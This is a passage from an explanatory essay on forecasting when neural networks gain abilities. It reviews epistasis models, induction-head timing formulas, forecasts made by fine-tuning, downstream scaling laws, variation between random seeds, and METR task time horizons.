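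Saphra also uses differences between seeds as evidence. A structure and a behaviour that vary together across many runs are more likely to be connected than ones that merely occur in the same model. She also expects a structure and the function it supports to appear together, but two independent skills can also appear together when they compete for the same weights. According to The Gradient's essay, observation has limits and causal claims require interventions, just as biologists test antibiotic resistance by exposing bacteria to antibiotics.

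Saphra takes questions and possible explanations from biology. Her argument would hold even if none of the equations of population genetics described training.

### What a successful prediction would look like

No published study seems to have used an epistasis model to predict when a network would gain a capability. Some have predicted related outcomes, such as how much accuracy is lost when two finished models are merged. Gilestro trained 39 pairs of specialised language models and asked both members of each pair the same questions. Pairs that disagreed more often lost more accuracy when merged, with a rank correlation of 0.45.

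*Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* (2026) predicts gains and losses of capability during training with 91% to nearly 100% accuracy in six systems. But it starts from a weight update that the training program has already computed, so it predicts only one update ahead. Few answers are likely to change in a single update, so always predicting no change might also be right most of the time.

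A real test would start well before the expected gain. Researchers would choose a skill with a few known parts, measure how strong each part is at an early checkpoint, and estimate how much each one speeds up the others. They could estimate these effects from separate runs that clamp one part at a time, or from short experiments on copies of the network.

A method from Lee (2026), *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, could help with this. Lee copied a network partway through training, changed one layer of the copy over 32 updates, then trained both versions under the same conditions, so any later difference between them came from the change. This measures how one layer affects another's learning, whereas removing part of a network measures how that part affects the network's answers.

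The experiments used 1,024 five-layer networks that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. Late in training, layers next to the changed one responded most, but early responses were weak and had no stable pattern. This is a problem for forecasting, which has to rely on early measurements. The study measured how widely each layer's weights were spread over different patterns, so researchers would have to adapt the method to study attention heads or skills.

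If the product model holds, the researchers should find that doubling the strength of one part of a two-part skill doubles the growth rate of the other. In a three-part skill, doubling the strengths of two parts should make the third grow four times as fast. The researchers could use these growth rates and the current strengths to calculate when the skill should appear.

The forecast would be much less certain with three parts than with two. Suppose the researchers estimate the parts' strength at 0.01 when the true value is 0.02. They would predict a wait of 4.6 time units instead of 3.9 with two parts, and 99 instead of about 49 with three. If they overlooked a weak part altogether, they would predict a date far too early.

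The researchers should publish the predicted date and a margin of error before the gain happens, and test the method on new seeds. They should also compare the method with simpler forecasts, such as the average date in earlier runs or a model in which skills don't interact, like that of Nam and colleagues. If the epistasis model does no better than these, its interactions don't improve the forecast.

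Predicting the date accurately would not show that the parts depend on each other, so the researchers should also predict how strengthening or suppressing one part will change the date, then test this in a new run. As a control, they could make an equally large change to an unrelated part, which should barely affect the date.

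## Has anyone forecast a sudden gain before it happened?

Researchers have forecast sudden gains with methods that don't involve epistasis. Some try to predict when a known circuit will form, and others the scale at which models will start to succeed at a known task. Abilities that nobody has thought of testing are the hardest to forecast.

A formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of past results, so a close fit is weak evidence that the formula will predict new ones. A better test is to hold out some results, fit the formula to the rest, and check its predictions against the held-out ones. The best test is to publish a forecast before the result exists, which few researchers have done.

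### When will induction heads form?

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two ordinary training settings largely determine when induction heads form. The batch size B is the number of passages the network reads before each update of its weights, and the context size C is the number of tokens in each passage. The researchers trained small language models on a billion tokens of web text with different values of B and C. They measured how strongly the best head in each model attended to the token that an induction head should copy, and dated the circuit to the point where this score began to rise suddenly. The number of updates needed to reach that point was about

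U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, this is 573,800 / (2.79 × 73.5), or about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so the circuit should start to form after about 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, because each update covers twice as much text.

The researchers fitted the formula to 35 models, including six Pythia models, and the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This correlation overstates the formula's accuracy because the number of tokens is the number of updates times B times C. The predicted and observed values therefore share two known factors, B and C, whose product ranged from about 500 to 2 million.

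A fairer test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the other seven, repeating this until every model had been left out once. The R² was between 0.77 and 0.93, so the formula has some predictive power. But the left-out models did not always have new settings, since all six Pythia models used the same batch and context sizes.

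They also trained three models with each of six settings, using different random seeds. The table compares the average result with the formula, which they had already fitted to one run from each setting.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates according to the formula | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
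| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The largest errors are more than a third, which chance alone doesn't explain, because runs with the same settings typically varied by 2% to 16%. The formula seems to overstate the effect of increasing the batch size when batches are already large. Going from a batch size of 128 to 512 reduced the number of updates by 16%, compared with a predicted 40%. For much larger batches, the formula would probably predict too early a date.

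Model size had no significant effect between 50 million and 7 billion weights, but the 95% confidence interval allows for the largest model needing anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many updates as the smallest. Baherwani and colleagues did find that larger Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence earlier on average, although they measured that ability rather than the attention pattern.

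The formula also gives a date for circuits that never form. For a batch size and context size of 16, it predicts induction heads after about 9 million tokens, but models with such short contexts still had none after a billion. The researchers left these runs out of the fit. They suspect that short passages contain too few repeated pairs of tokens, and they tested this idea with 60 models trained on artificial text. Let p be the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage, and q the share of those that are followed by the same token as before. Induction heads formed roughly where

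q > 0.156 / p^0.378

If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of them must be followed by the same token as before. If half are repeats, about 20% is enough. The researchers fitted this boundary to all 60 models and didn't test it on new ones.

Both formulas use the training settings and the statistics of the text. They don't include a dependency graph, or even the fact that the circuit has a previous-token head, so they can't predict how the date would change if a researcher supplied one part of the circuit or suppressed another. They also apply only to ordinary next-token training. Zucchet and colleagues found that longer sequences delayed learning in their artificial task, whereas longer passages of natural text make induction heads form earlier, probably because each update then includes more tokens and more repetition.

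### Using fine-tuning to look ahead

Developers usually care less about when a circuit will form than about whether a larger model will be able to do a task, which is hard to predict if every existing model is still guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got information from such models by briefly finetuning them on the task. Finetuned models began to beat chance at an earlier stage of their original training, and more task examples moved this point earlier still.

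They describe a model's progress by its loss L on ordinary text, because models of different sizes with the same loss performed similarly. A model's score on a task stays at a floor until the loss falls below a threshold E, then rises in a straight line:

score = floor + slope × max(E − L, 0)

The threshold depends on the number D of task examples used in fine-tuning:

E = c + k (log D)^α

The researchers fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of task data and use the results to estimate c, k and α. They then extend the curve down to the few examples that would fit in a prompt, which gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

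As an invented example, let α be 1. Suppose models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples start to beat chance at a loss of 2.10, and models fine-tuned on 500 examples at 2.00. Each tenfold reduction in data lowers the threshold by 0.10, so a model with only five examples in its prompt should start to beat chance at a loss of 1.80.

The test used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of the version with 3 billion weights, which was at or near chance on all four tasks, and held out the versions with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold, and succeeded on all four tasks. They then removed the later checkpoints of the small model to see how far ahead the method could work:

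| Task | What it asks for | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answers to exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | Solutions to school mathematics problems | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answers to everyday questions | 1.9 |

This is the most direct evidence that researchers can forecast an ability before models show it. However, the larger models already existed. The researchers also compared alternative formulas on the same four tasks, so errors on a new task might be larger. On GSM8K, a forecast from an intermediate checkpoint failed, although forecasts from earlier and later checkpoints succeeded.

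A margin of 0.1 in loss also allows a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues made one forecast about models that did not exist, using Meta's Llama 2 and APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16% of them. They predicted that the ability would appear after the loss had fallen by another 0.15, which would require about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). If a fall of 0.15 takes 4.6 times as many weights, a fall of 0.1 takes about 2.8 times as many. A forecast for models of this size could therefore count as successful and still be wrong about the necessary size by nearly a factor of three. For smaller models, the same margin allows a smaller error in size, because their loss falls faster as they grow.

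Nobody has been able to check the APPS forecast, because it applies only to a larger Llama 2 trained on the same data. There also seems to be no published case in which someone used the method to forecast a frontier model's abilities before its release.

Later methods mostly look for a better signal in small models. PassUntil, described in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), measures success finely enough to detect progress even when a model almost always fails. If a small model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and a larger one solves it once in 10,000, an ordinary test scores both at zero, but their success rates already show a trend. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the PassUntil study tested models with up to 2.4 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in much larger ones. A 2026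 method called rBridge uses a frontier model's written reasoning to make a small model's loss reflect the target task more closely. The frontier model presumably must already be able to do the task, so rBridge can help developers plan their own models but can't reveal an ability that no model has.

### When scores follow a trend, and when they don't

Forecasting is easier once models have started to succeed. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but the small models could already solve some of the problems.

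Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose a simple formula for such trends. Let Q be accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, and let C now stand for training compute. Then

−log Q = A / C^α

where A and α are different for each benchmark. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of held-out models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was about two percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K.

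This formula can produce a curve that looks like a sudden gain. Suppose that a model scores 10% and α is 0.3:

| Training compute, relative to this model | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 56% |

The same law holds throughout, but someone who had only the two smallest models would probably see no ability. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance because those scores were too noisy. Their method can therefore predict how a visible ability will grow, but they haven't shown that it can predict when one will first appear.

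*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related models' scores to their loss on ordinary text. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

Small choices could also change the result. In one comparison, models trained on one text collection seemed to learn a question-answering task sooner than those trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on code instead of web text. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean trend in another. The two sets differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices in the test.

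The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues trained their models in a consistent way, chose well-known benchmarks and dropped results near chance. Lourie and colleagues included tasks on which the models might still have been too weak to improve, and they counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, although the formula with log Q can describe one. They attribute one missing trend to models that were too similar in loss. The 39% figure is therefore not a general success rate for forecasts, but it does show that developers can't assume a particular task will follow a trend. An evaluator worried about a new ability often has no earlier results to check for one.

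### Why the forecast should be a probability

All these methods predict a single curve, but runs that differ only in their random seed can give very different results. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 small transformers of each size on a counting task. With one seed, performance jumped between two neighbouring sizes, and with another it rose almost in a straight line.

On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain network size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy had been rising gradually. The first successes appeared abruptly, once the network had three layers or two attention heads per layer, but most runs of that size still failed. This suggests that learning the task requires a minimum size, which may be much smaller than the size at which a typical run succeeds.

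Suppose that the chance of learning a skill is 20% in a small model, 50% in a medium one and 80% in a large one. If several teams each train one model of each size, each team has a 32% chance that only the large model succeeds, a 32% chance that only the medium and large ones succeed, and a 20% chance that a smaller model succeeds while a larger one fails. The teams could therefore disagree about the size at which the skill emerges, even though the underlying chances are the same.

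Larger models are not always more consistent from one training run to the next. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Most three-layer runs got about 70% of new sentences right. Most six-layer runs got every sentence right, but some followed the wrong rule and got every sentence wrong. A forecast of 100% accuracy for six-layer models would have failed on those runs.

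Zhao and colleagues found that the training losses of their language models formed a single cluster, even though the same models split into groups on the exam questions. A forecast based only on general loss would therefore give nearly the same prediction for runs that succeed and runs that fail.

A better forecast would give both the probability that a run learns the skill and the expected score if it does. Estimating that probability takes many runs. If one run in ten succeeds, ten runs in a row still have a 35% chance of all failing. Developers can't afford to train a frontier model dozens of times, so they would have to estimate the probability from smaller models and then check their forecasts across many skills. If the forecasts are accurate, about 70% of the skills given a 70% chance of appearing should appear.

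Timing seems less random for some circuits than for others. Aoyama and colleagues found that the point at which induction heads began to form differed only slightly between seeds. For a circuit that forms in every ordinary run, a forecast can reasonably give a point in training with a margin of error, but for a skill that only some runs learn, it also needs a probability of success.

### Forecasting overall ability

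Forecasters often avoid these difficulties by predicting an average over many tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of this kind, based on more than a hundred software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert would take.

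*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have sped up since 2024. Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Starting from five hours, the horizon would reach about 16 hours after a year if it doubled every seven months, and about 54 hours if it doubled every three and a half months.

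*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast published before the result was known. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

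The March estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the set were long enough. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, which makes it harder to judge a forecast like this one.

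The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that made every horizon twice as long would not change the doubling time.

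But equal steps on this scale are not equally difficult for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A steady improvement in the underlying ability could raise the time horizon quickly through the first range and more slowly afterwards.

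A trend can also change when developers start training models differently. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several overall measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can greatly improve performance without changing pretraining compute. A forecast based only on pretraining compute would miss such a gain.

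Even an accurate forecast of the time horizon can't be used to predict which ability will come next. Two models with a horizon of five hours can fail on different tasks, and a sudden gain on one task barely changes an average over a hundred tasks. As in the quantization model, the average can rise smoothly because many skills appear at different times.

### Abilities that nobody has listed

Researchers have made the least progress in forecasting unforeseen abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) repeats Deep Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 point that larger models are predictably better overall, but it is impossible to say in advance which abilities will emerge or when. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) similarly says there is still no theory of which tasks models will master just by getting larger and which require a change in their internal structure.

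No published work seems to have used a map of prerequisites to forecast what a frontier model would learn. A reliable map could help, because if a model had mastered all but one of the skills needed for a dangerous task, evaluators would know which skill to watch. Liu and colleagues predicted learning curves from function vectors, but only for runs in which the model could already do the task some of the time. The percolation theory of Lubana and colleagues predicts how a transition shifts but not when it happens.

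Existing skill maps have other purposes. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* uses them to classify reasoning tasks, such as by whether the steps form a single chain or separate branches that later join. *CurLL* (2025) arranges skills in developmental stages and uses a prerequisite map to interpret how models learn from one stage to the next. A language model guessed the prerequisites and rated the strength of each from 1 to 5. The researchers checked that skills in later stages had more prerequisites, as they expected, but this could be true even if many of the links were wrong. The check also doesn't show that a network needs the same prerequisites as a child.

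The nearest practical alternative is to find easier tasks whose scores predict later success on a harder one. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a 2024 method of this kind, and reports that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. The method relies on correlation, so the easier tasks don't have to be prerequisites, and the correlation might not hold in a model trained on different data. Someone also has to choose the harder task in advance. Similarly, a map of prerequisites could point to untested combinations of the skills it includes, but not to a skill that nobody had included.
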